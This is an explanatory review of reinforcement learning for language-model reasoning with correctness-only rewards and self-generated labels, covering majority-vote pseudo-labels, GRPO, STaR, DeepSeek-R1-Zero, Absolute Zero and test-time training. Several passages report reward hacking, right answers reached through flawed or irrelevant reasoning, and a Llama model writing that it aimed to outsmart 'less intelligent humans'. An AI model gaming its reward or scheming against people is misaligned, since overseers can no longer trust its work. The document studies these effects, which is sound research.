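# Training language models to reason with self-generated labels and correctness-only rewards

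## How a model can supply its own training signal

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) after a given text. It acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, by learning to predict enormous amounts of text, nearly all of it written by people. Developers then train it further, often by reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, a procedure gives the answer a number called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers with high rewards more probable. In the version that made chatbots usable, the rewards came from a second model, called a reward model, which developers trained on people's comparisons of answers.

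Training for mathematics and programming can often do without the raters, because a machine can check the final answer. The model being trained is called the policy. Given a question, it produces each possible answer with some probability. A rollout is one sampled attempt, including both the reasoning and the final answer. Because sampling is random, eight rollouts on one question may well end in three different answers. A gold label is a reference answer from outside the model that the trainers treat as correct.

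A correctness-only reward depends only on the final answer, and is usually 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name still used for this approach, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Its method keeps the training objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback but replaces the reward model with a verification function. A well-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the developers used no human-written reasoning, only rules that checked the answer and the format of the output.

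A correctness-only reward does not score the reasoning that leads to an answer, and that reasoning can be wrong. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that was asked whether Albany, Georgia is the most populous Albany in the United States. The model correctly answered no, but both of the population figures it relied on were slightly off. A correctness-only reward would still give that rollout the full reward.

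### What "without human feedback" can mean

Researchers use this phrase, or close relatives of it, for three arrangements that have little in common beyond the absence of a rater.

In the simplest method, the reward comes from a stored answer. A person writes the question and its solution before training, and a short program then compares the model's answer with the stored one. No one looks at the rollouts, but the method still depends on that earlier human work. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) ranks training methods by how much continuing human input they need. It places stored answers at the lowest level, alongside direct human ratings, because every new question needs a new answer, and those answers are expensive in expert subjects.

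A second possibility is an external checker, such as an interpreter that runs the model's program against tests, or a proof checker like Lean, which accepts a formal proof only if every step follows. The checker's verdict doesn't depend on the model's opinion, and one checker can judge any number of attempts. People still write the tests, however. For *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote 164 programming problems by hand, with an average of 7.7 tests each, so that the problems would not already be in the GitHub code used to train their model. A program can pass all its tests and still fail on an input that nobody thought of. Proof checkers are stricter, but Yang and colleagues point out that they confirm only that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the formal statement captures the intended theorem.

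*Absolute Zero* (2025) trains a single model to both invent coding tasks and solve them. A code interpreter serves as the checker, running each proposed task to create a gold solution, as *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains. If the task is to predict a program's output, for instance, the interpreter runs the program to get the correct answer. The designers supplied no questions or answers, but they did choose the programming language, the three families of task and the rules for rewarding a good proposal.

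In the remaining arrangement, the reward is intrinsic, meaning it comes from the model's own outputs, with no outside verdict. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) sorts intrinsic rewards into two families. One uses the model's confidence, computed from the probabilities it gives to its own tokens, and the other uses agreement among several rollouts. A pseudo-label is an answer that a model produces and that training treats as correct. The pseudo-teacher is whatever produces the pseudo-label, and it may be the current policy, an earlier copy of it or a different model. Label accuracy is the share of pseudo-labels that equal the gold label.

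People still contribute when the reward is intrinsic. They choose the questions, and they write the program that extracts a final answer from the model's reasoning and the rule that decides whether "1/2" and "0.5" are the same answer. He and colleagues note that many general tasks have no suitable rule, which is one reason why so much of this research is about mathematics. People also wrote the pretraining text, from which the model got whatever tendency it has to be right. But an intrinsic reward brings no fresh evidence about a particular answer. It can give full reward to a wrong answer because the model gives that answer often, whereas a gold label or a decent test would keep giving it none.

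### Majority voting

The most common pseudo-label is a majority vote, which began as a way to answer questions without further training. Wang and colleagues, who called the method self-consistency, prompted a model to reason step by step, sampled 40 rollouts per question and chose the most frequent final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. With Google's PaLM-540B, voting raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to 74.4%, from 56.5% for a single attempt that always took the most probable next token.

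Voting over several rollouts can correct a mistake made in a single attempt. In one example, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. The single attempt subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled rollouts reached the correct answer of 25, one by subtracting both distances from 60 and the other by first placing the second stop at mile 45. The method rests on the hypothesis that different correct lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to produce many different wrong answers. Results on GSM8K fit this hypothesis, since the winning answer was correct more often when a larger share of rollouts agreed on it.

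The hypothesis describes a tendency, which should weaken when a question has only two possible answers, because all wrong answers are then the same. Voting amplifies whichever answer is already ahead. If each rollout on a yes-or-no question is independently right with probability 0.6, a majority of 15 is right about 79% of the time. If that probability is 0.4, the majority is right only about 21% of the time, and further rollouts make it worse. Voting also can't find an answer that the model never gives. On a puzzle about joining the last letters of four words, the smallest model that Wang and colleagues tried scored 0.0% both before and after voting.

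A question has a false majority when the policy's most frequent answer to it is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) state in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that there is generally no way to identify false majorities without outside supervision, because a decisive wrong vote can look as reliable as a decisive right one. Although low agreement is a useful warning, high agreement does little to show that the answer is correct.

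To turn the vote into a reward takes a few lines of code, which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, print in full. The program extracts the final answer from every rollout, finds the most frequent one, and gives a reward of 1 to the rollouts that match it and 0 to the others. (The initials stand for test-time reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on the unlabelled test questions themselves.)

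### From rewards to updates: GRPO

Training requires an algorithm that uses rewards to adjust the model's parameters. The usual choice in this field is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO doesn't need this network because it compares each rollout's reward with those of other rollouts on the same question.

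1. Draw a batch of questions and keep a frozen copy of the current policy.
2. From that copy, sample a group of G rollouts for each question. The *DeepSeekMath* team used 64.
3. Give each rollout i a reward, rᵢ.
4. Convert the rewards into advantages, by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

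5. Adjust the parameters so that the tokens of rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and those of rollouts with a negative advantage less so.
6. Discard the rollouts and start again with the updated policy.

When the reward depends only on the final answer, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. A false start that the model later corrected is therefore reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem.

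Two mechanisms limit the size of the change in step 5, but neither affects whether the change is in the right direction. For each token, the algorithm computes the ratio of its new probability to its probability under the frozen copy, and the objective stops rewarding further movement once that ratio has moved past a set margin in the favoured direction. The algorithm also penalises the policy's overall distance from a reference model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

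The formula works with rewards from any source. *DeepSeekMath* itself used a learned reward model. Replacing a gold label with a majority vote changes only step 3.

### One question, scored twice

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 15, and in a group of eight rollouts, five end in 12, two in 15 and one in 9. The group has a false majority because most of its rollouts agree on a wrong answer.

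Under the gold label, the two rollouts that reached 15 get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct rollout therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each incorrect one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58.

Under the majority vote, the pseudo-label is 12, so five rollouts get a reward of 1 and three get 0. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375) ≈ 0.484. The rollouts that reached 12 now have an advantage of (1 − 0.625)/0.484 ≈ +0.77, and the other three, which include the correct ones, have an advantage of (0 − 0.625)/0.484 ≈ −1.29.

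| Final answer | Rollouts | Reward (gold label) | Advantage (gold label) | Reward (majority vote) | Advantage (majority vote) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +0.77 |
| 15 (correct) | 2 | 1 | +1.73 | 0 | −1.29 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.29 |

(These figures divide by the number of rollouts when computing the standard deviation. Some software divides by one less, which shrinks all of them by about 6%. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.)

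When more than half of the group agrees on a wrong answer, the wrong label pushes each correct rollout down harder than it pushes each rollout with that answer up. If p is the share of rollouts with reward 1, each of those has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each of the others has −√(p/(1 − p)). For example, if seven of eight rollouts give the same wrong answer and the eighth is correct, the seven each get +0.38 and the correct one gets −2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the general effect: dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions on which nearly all rollouts score alike. The effect vanishes when all rollouts agree, because every reward then equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.

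One such update changes the policy very little. If it makes 12 slightly more common on this question, the next vote will favour 12 slightly more strongly. But updates on other questions change the same parameters and may have the opposite effect, so the arithmetic of a single group is not enough to predict the result of a whole training run.

### Pseudo-labels before language models

Training a network on its own guesses is an old idea in image classification. Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, gave a network a small set of labelled images and a large set without labels. For each unlabelled image, he used the class the network rated most probable as the true label, and he recomputed this guess at every update. With 600 labelled handwritten digits, the error on test images fell from 8.57% to 5.03%. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) treats this as the start of the method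 in deep learning for vision. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, found that a network trained naively in this way fits its own wrong labels, grows more confident in them and becomes resistant to correction, which they called confirmation bias. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the naive method with 4,000 true labels had an error of 11.40%. Training on blends of pairs of images and their labels reduced this to 7.16%. With only 500 true labels, the error with blending was still 32.10%, so they also guaranteed a minimum number of truly labelled images in every batch. Lee's network also had true labels in every batch, whereas a policy that trains purely on its own majority votes has none.

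### Measuring accuracy

Three measures recur in the experiments, and they can give very different results. Pass@1 is the accuracy of a single attempt. Because one attempt is noisy, researchers usually average over several. Zuo and colleagues use 16 per question in their main experiments. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, and maj@k is the accuracy of the majority answer among k attempts.

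Chen and colleagues worked out how to estimate pass@k properly. Generate n attempts with n at least as large as k, count the number c that are correct, and compute for each problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the probability that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, are all wrong. Averaging over problems gives the score. Computing 1 − (1 − pass@1)ᵏ from an estimated pass@1 instead gives a biased result. The code-writing model Codex solved 28.8% of the 164 handwritten problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. The second figure assumes that a working attempt can be identified, which is done here with tests.

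In the worked example, two of the eight rollouts are right, so pass@1 is 25%. Pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%, and pass@8 is 100% because the group contains the correct answer. Maj@8 is zero because the majority answer is wrong. Training on majority-vote labels can therefore reinforce a wrong answer even when the model sometimes produces the right one.

All of these measures need gold labels, even when training uses none. Without them, a collapse in which true accuracy falls while the self-generated reward stays high or rises would look like progress.

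## Experiments that reward only correct final answers

When the reward comes from a gold label or a sound checker, a wrong answer gets no reward even if most samples agree on it, but the reasoning is still not graded. Researchers have trained models this way since at least 2022. Accuracy has risen a great deal, but the reasoning and the model's confidence have not always improved with it.

### STaR: keep the reasoning that reaches the answer

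Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, began with thousands of questions that had known answers but no worked solutions, plus about ten examples with the reasoning written out. STaR stands for Self-Taught Reasoner. The model was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. One round goes like this:

1. Show the model the worked examples and a new question, and let it write its reasoning (a "rationale") and an answer.
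2. Keep the rationale if the answer equals the gold label.
3. If the answer is wrong, ask again with the gold label supplied as a hint. Keep the new rationale if it ends in the right answer, but delete the hint from the stored copy, as if the model had needed no help.
4. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on everything kept, which means continuing its next-token training on those texts.
5. Return to step 1 with the fine-tuned model, and stop when accuracy levels off.

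The hint lets the model learn from questions it fails. Without it, the model would stop improving once it could solve no new training questions. The procedure without the hint approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0, but unlike GRPO, it discards failed rollouts instead of making them less likely.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday life, GPT-J scored 36.6% when given only worked examples and 60.0% after training to answer directly. STaR scored 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them, close to the 73.0% of a directly trained GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger. On sums of numbers with up to five digits, STaR reached 89.5% after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a model trained without reasoning. Scores were much lower on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, where STaR got 10.7% and direct training got 5.8%.

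Zelikman and colleagues reported several limits. The starting model must already do better than chance, and the older and smaller GPT-2 could not start improving even on arithmetic. On questions with few possible answers, such as yes-or-no questions, many poor rationales still reached the right answer, and the researchers had no way to filter these out. When they sampled more randomly to collect more correct answers, they got more right answers with wrong reasoning, and in arithmetic the written working degenerated into nonsense and learning stalled. They also suggested replacing the gold label with a majority vote, which would remove the need for known answers.

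### DeepSeek-R1-Zero: the same idea at scale

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a far larger experiment. The DeepSeek team applied GRPO directly to the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base. They left out human-written reasoning because they hypothesized that it might limit what the model would try. They gave the answer and format rewards equal weight. They avoided learned reward models for these tasks because a policy can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, known as reward hacking.

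Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts over 10,400 steps. The main test was the 2024 AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so lucky guesses are rare. Pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and majority voting raised the final model's score to 86.7%. The model also did well in programming competitions and on graduate-level science questions.

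Responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model began to check its work and try other approaches. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its reasoning, which the DeepSeek team called an "aha moment". *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) attributes the growth in length to the reward, which favours longer reasoning because it reaches the right answer more often on average. When the team doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, accuracy and response length both jumped.

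The model's defects were mostly in qualities the reward didn't measure. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and it was weak at writing and open-ended questions. For the successor, DeepSeek-R1, the team added thousands of examples of readable reasoning and a reward for the share of words in the target language. The language reward slightly lowered performance. The team also used reward models trained on preferences, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer use risked reward hacking. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on the same AIME benchmark, according to Nature Asia's press release on the peer-reviewed version of the paper. The extra data and rewards therefore improved readability and breadth much more than performance in competition mathematics.

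### Absolute Zero: the model writes the questions too

DeepSeek-R1-Zero still needed a large stock of questions with answers. *Absolute Zero* removes that stock by having the model propose tasks about short Python programs. Every task consists of a program, an input and an output, with one of them missing:

- In deduction, the model sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and must find an input that produces it. Any input that works is correct.
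- In induction, it sees some inputs and outputs plus a short description, and writes a program. Hidden examples then test that program, which discourages simply listing the visible cases.

The interpreter rejects a proposal if the program crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives different outputs on two runs. The researchers supplied only one program at the start, which returns its input unchanged.

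The same model gets rewards for solving tasks and for proposing them. If $\bar r$ is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The formula rewards the proposer most for the hardest tasks that the solver can still solve, although the stated aim is to favour moderately difficult ones. With eight attempts, one success earns the proposer 0.875, while four successes earn 0.5.

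Training a 7-billion-parameter coding model from Alibaba's Qwen family this way raised its average over coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 curated mathematics problems. Training on coding puzzles raised the Qwen model's mathematics average from 23.9 to 39.1, but several models trained on mathematics did better, the best scoring 45.8. Larger models gained more: 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model from Meta, gained only 3.2. These scores come from a single deterministic attempt per question, and one extra correct answer on AIME moves the score on that test by 3.3 points, so small differences mean little.

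Yang and colleagues point out that generated tasks help only while they remain diverse, solvable and relevant. Tests in *Absolute Zero* support the need for diversity. The proposer normally sees its earlier tasks, with instructions to write different ones. When it no longer saw them, the mathematics average fell by about five points. Leaving the proposer untrained had a smaller effect, lowering the overall average by 1.4 points.

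The Llama model also produced some reasoning that worried the researchers. In one response, it wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers called this an "uh-oh moment" and concluded that such training still needs oversight. A strange passage is weak evidence of a lasting goal, but the reward would have been the same with or without it as long as the answer was right.

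### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A random guess earns the reward more often when there are fewer possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, it succeeds half the time, and in a group of eight such guesses the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1/2)⁸, or 99.6%. More realistically, suppose a model works out the answer properly on 20% of its attempts and guesses at random on the other 80%. On a yes-or-no question, it earns the reward on 20% + 40% = 60% of attempts, and two thirds of those successes are guesses.

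| Possible answers | Attempts that earn the reward | Share of rewarded attempts that are guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (yes or no) | 60% | 67% |
| 5 (as in CommonsenseQA) | 36% | 44% |
| 1,000 (as in AIME) | 20.1% | 0.4% |

A model that isn't guessing can still reach a correct answer through poor reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues found that many of the rationales STaR kept asserted that the chosen option had the property in the question without explaining why. In an example from *ContextRL* (2026), the model chose the correct option but described two magnets as attracting each other, although the picture showed their south poles facing, so they would repel. *FAPO* (2025) reports that correct answers with flawed reasoning persist throughout training. Early on they speed up learning, because the model can't yet produce fully correct solutions. Later they may hold it back by reinforcing the flawed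 reasoning. When the researchers penalised these answers, their share fell and scores on difficult mathematics and science tests improved.

There is a decent argument that the problem should shrink by itself. If correct reasoning nearly always gives the right answer and incorrect reasoning almost never does, a reward for answers is nearly a reward for reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* shows that in that ideal case, GRPO gives correct reasoning a positive expected advantage and incorrect reasoning a negative one. Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *RL-STaR*, prove a related result for a simplified version of STaR. If the starting model beats random guessing at every reasoning step, or ties at one step and beats it at the rest, incorrect steps fade from the training data over the rounds.

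The smallest example shows that the starting condition matters. A problem has two steps with two options each, and two wrong steps cancel out. If each step is right with probability 0.6, the answer is right 0.36 + 0.16 = 52% of the time, and 0.36/0.52 = 69% of the solutions that pass the check are valid. After the model fits those solutions exactly, each step is right with probability 0.69, then 0.84 and 0.96 in the next rounds. If the probability starts at 0.4 instead, the answer is still right 52% of the time, so the reward is the same. But the probability of a right step falls to 0.31, then 0.16 and 0.04, while the accuracy of the final answers climbs towards 100% because the model learns to make two mistakes that cancel out. Real errors seldom cancel like this, and the proof assumes that each step depends only on the one before. Even so, a model with a systematic misconception could start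 out wrong often enough for training to reinforce its errors.

A rationale can also be harmless but irrelevant, if the model would have given the same answer without it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested for this in two ways. To measure causal importance, they cut the reasoning off at successive points, forced an answer, and compared the probability of the final answer with its probability given the full reasoning. To measure sufficiency, they deleted the stated answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another model, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning counts as sufficient if the other model gives the same answer both times.

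Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle. Accuracy improved, but the causal importance of the reasoning fell on 19 of the tasks and its sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy had gained more than 50 points. On tasks where both ended up low, training the model to answer without reasoning gave similar gains. The model is small and can often solve these puzzles directly, so the result may not carry over to long competition problems. But where the model doesn't need the reasoning, an answer-only reward does little to encourage useful reasoning. They also found that fine-tuning beforehand on a small set of good solutions fixed the problem, as did adding both measures to the reward. The second fix kept the accuracy of ordinary training and needed no expert solutions.

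### What happens to confidence

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A correctness-only reward doesn't reward calibration because, as *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) observes, a wrong answer gets the same reward whether or not the model was sure of it.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO. Accuracy improved and average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, but a measure of overconfidence also rose, from 0.312 to 0.362.

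The evidence for STaR is more mixed. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EPICAR*, argue that training only on successes makes a model overconfident because it never learns what its own failures look like. Their alternative, EPICAR, keeps the failures for a second task, in which the model answers yes or no to whether one of its own solutions is correct. The probability of "yes" serves as its confidence. They ran three rounds of each method on MATH, a collection of competition problems. They scored calibration by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups, weighted by group size, so a perfect score is zero.

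| Model | Accuracy: start / STaR / EPICAR | Calibration error: start / STaR / EPICAR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 3.30% / 3.46% / 3.30% | 0.841 / 0.838 / 0.871 |
| Llama-3-3B | 7.56% / 7.38% / 8.58% | 0.376 / 0.382 / 0.108 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.30% / 13.46% / 14.42% | 0.496 / 0.494 / 0.415 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 41.44% / 38.16% / 42.34% | 0.101 / 0.124 / 0.297 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 40.66% / 43.20% / 43.50% | 0.093 / 0.273 / 0.137 |
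| Qwen-3-8B | 45.86% / 49.52% / 49.76% | 0.196 / 0.179 / 0.131 |

The evidence that STaR damages calibration comes mostly from one model, Qwen-3-4B, whose calibration error nearly tripled. The error changed little in the other models, and fell slightly in Qwen-3-8B. The evidence that EPICAR helps is more convincing, because it had lower calibration error than STaR in all four models with at least 3 billion parameters, though it made calibration worse in the two smallest models.

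Another remedy changes the reward itself. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduces reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model states a confidence q between 0 and 1 along with its answer. With z equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

A correct answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81. A wrong answer with only 10% confidence earns −0.01. For an answer that is right with probability p, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence is also p, and it then equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly. Guessing at random on a yes-or-no question and stating 50% confidence has an expected reward of 0.25, compared with 0.5 under a correctness-only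 reward.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the penalty must have an upper limit. A logarithmic penalty would grow without limit as the model's confidence in a wrong answer approached 100%. If the model had a 50% chance of being right and honestly reported that confidence, its expected reward would be 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0, so the model would do better by answering incorrectly on purpose.

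The MIT researchers report that RLCR substantially improves calibration and keeps accuracy high, while ordinary reinforcement learning makes calibration worse. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, however, found that existing calibration methods lowered accuracy in tests on Qwen3-8B. One likely difficulty is that the policy learns only from the confidence values it states, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes. If it states 95% in every rollout, it never learns that 60% would have earned a higher reward.

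### New ability, or the same solutions more often?

Higher accuracy could mean that the model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now finds solutions on the first try that it used to find on the fiftieth. The second would be sharpening, a shift of probability towards answers that the model was already more likely to give. To distinguish the two, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models' pass@k at large k before and after training in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

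With one attempt per problem (k = 1), the trained models solved more problems than the original models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, an original 32-billion-parameter model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. An original model could solve nearly all the AIME problems that its trained version could. Results were similar across six reinforcement learning algorithms. By contrast, a model trained by distillation, which means learning from a stronger model's written solutions, stayed ahead of the original at every k.

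A model given enough attempts can reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved. The original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They found the same pattern in programming, where passing every test by luck is very unlikely. They also argue that the original model could already have produced the trained model's reasoning, because it assigns that reasoning a high probability. The evidence for this is weaker, since the analysis used only two AIME problems.

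Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed reply in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They accept that pass@256 falls but dispute what the fall means. If one of eight rollouts solves a problem, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is already 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, or practically 1. Further training on that problem can't raise its pass@256. It can only concentrate the model on fewer kinds of solution, which may make it less able to solve other problems.

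Their experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B fit this account. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks crept from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 dropped from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the original model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, though more went the other way. When the researchers updated the model only on problems with no success among the eight rollouts, pass@256 rose above the original model's level on difficult benchmarks. (GRPO would learn nothing from such a group, but their formulation scores a wrong answer as −1, which can still push the sampled mistakes down.)

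That last result is the best evidence against a fixed ceiling, but some of the "unsolvable" problems may have been ones the model already solved very rarely, with training making those successes common. A problem with a true success rate of one in a thousand has a 77% chance of producing no success in 256 attempts. This possibility matters a good deal for explaining where the ability came from, though it hardly matters to someone who can make only a few hundred attempts.

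Other 2026 papers disagree. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that training can make a model stop solving problems that it originally solved only occasionally, and that the paper's own protective method helps mainly by preventing these losses. This evidence comes from one model family and two mathematics benchmarks. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines the models' internal representations and concludes that training changes the final distribution of outputs, but not how the models represent arithmetic errors. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can increase reasoning capacity when it follows a planned sequence of tasks.

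The sharpening account is well supported for ordinary training runs on small and medium-sized open models. Most of the gain is in how reliably the model finds solutions it could already reach, and some rare solutions disappear. These results do not establish a general limit on reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model with much more training would eventually overtake the original, and the experiment on zero-success problems suggests that the choice of training questions also matters.

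## Experiments that train on the model's own answers

If correctness-only training mostly makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach, gold labels may matter less than they seem to. Several groups have trained without them, rewarding the model for giving consistent answers or for being confident. Scores rose, sometimes nearly as much as with gold labels. But some models' scores also rose with random rewards, which weakens the evidence that self-generated labels caused the gains.

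### Fine-tuning on the majority answer

Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, turned self-consistency voting into a training method. They sampled 32 rollouts per training question from PaLM-540B and kept every rollout that ended in the majority answer, whether or not that answer was correct. Then they fine-tuned the model on a mix of copies of these rollouts, some with the reasoning and some with only the answer.

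On GSM8K, training raised the accuracy of a single attempt from 56.5% to 73.5%, and the accuracy of voting across several attempts from 74.4% to 82.1%. Training on answers without the reasoning raised single-attempt accuracy to only 61.6%. With the reasoning included, voting accuracy also rose on five other benchmarks, by between 1.1 and 4.8 points. Training on questions from all six benchmarks improved results on other tests too, such as algebra word problems (35.8% to 39.0%).

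The wrong labels did little damage here because most of them had few votes. On GSM8K, majority answers with more votes were more often correct. Each rollout that agreed with the majority became training text, so a question on which 30 rollouts agreed had three times the weight of one on which 10 did. Wrong labels would do more damage if a model's rollouts often all gave the same wrong answer.

Huang and colleagues also found that the best sampling temperature for voting rose from 0.7 to 1.2 after training. Temperature controls how random the sampling is. They attribute the increase to less varied output from the trained model, which would be an early sign of sharpening.

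### Test-time reinforcement learning

Huang and colleagues took one majority vote over the starting model's answers and trained on the result. In TTRL, Zuo and colleagues repeated the vote at every step. They sampled 64 rollouts per question from the current policy, took the majority answer as the pseudo-label, scored 32 of the rollouts against it, and updated the policy with GRPO.

TTRL trains on the test questions themselves, so the researchers trained a separate copy of each model on each benchmark, then measured its accuracy on the same problems. Training lasted 10 episodes on MATH-500 (500 competition problems), 30 on AMC (an easier competition than AIME) and 80 on AIME 2024. If an episode is one pass through the questions, each model made about 5,000 attempts at each AIME problem.

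The model has practised at length on the problems it is scored on, so its score isn't comparable with an ordinary test score on new problems. The training uses no gold labels, so this isn't cheating in the usual sense. The score is relevant to someone who has a fixed batch of hard questions and wants the best possible answers to them. Some of the learning carries over to other problems, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on the benchmarks it hadn't trained on.

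Versions of the paper differ, and the figures below come from a revision that cites work from June 2025. Each figure is an average over 16 sampled attempts per question for most models and 4 for DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, which was allowed much longer answers.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 |
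| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.0 → 13.3 | 19.4 → 31.3 | 43.9 → 61.6 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8 → 0.0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 51.7 → 69.2 | 81.6 → 88.9 | 89.6 → 90.9 |

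The same revision also reports accuracy from a single deterministic attempt per question. By that measure, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rises from 16.7% to 43.3% on AIME 2024, which is why two different figures circulate for the same experiment.

The gains shrink when the model has less prior knowledge of the subject. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. When Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by difficulty and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each level separately, the model gained 45.4 points on the easiest problems and 16.8 on the hardest. Training failed on AIME 2024 under some settings, including a lower sampling temperature.

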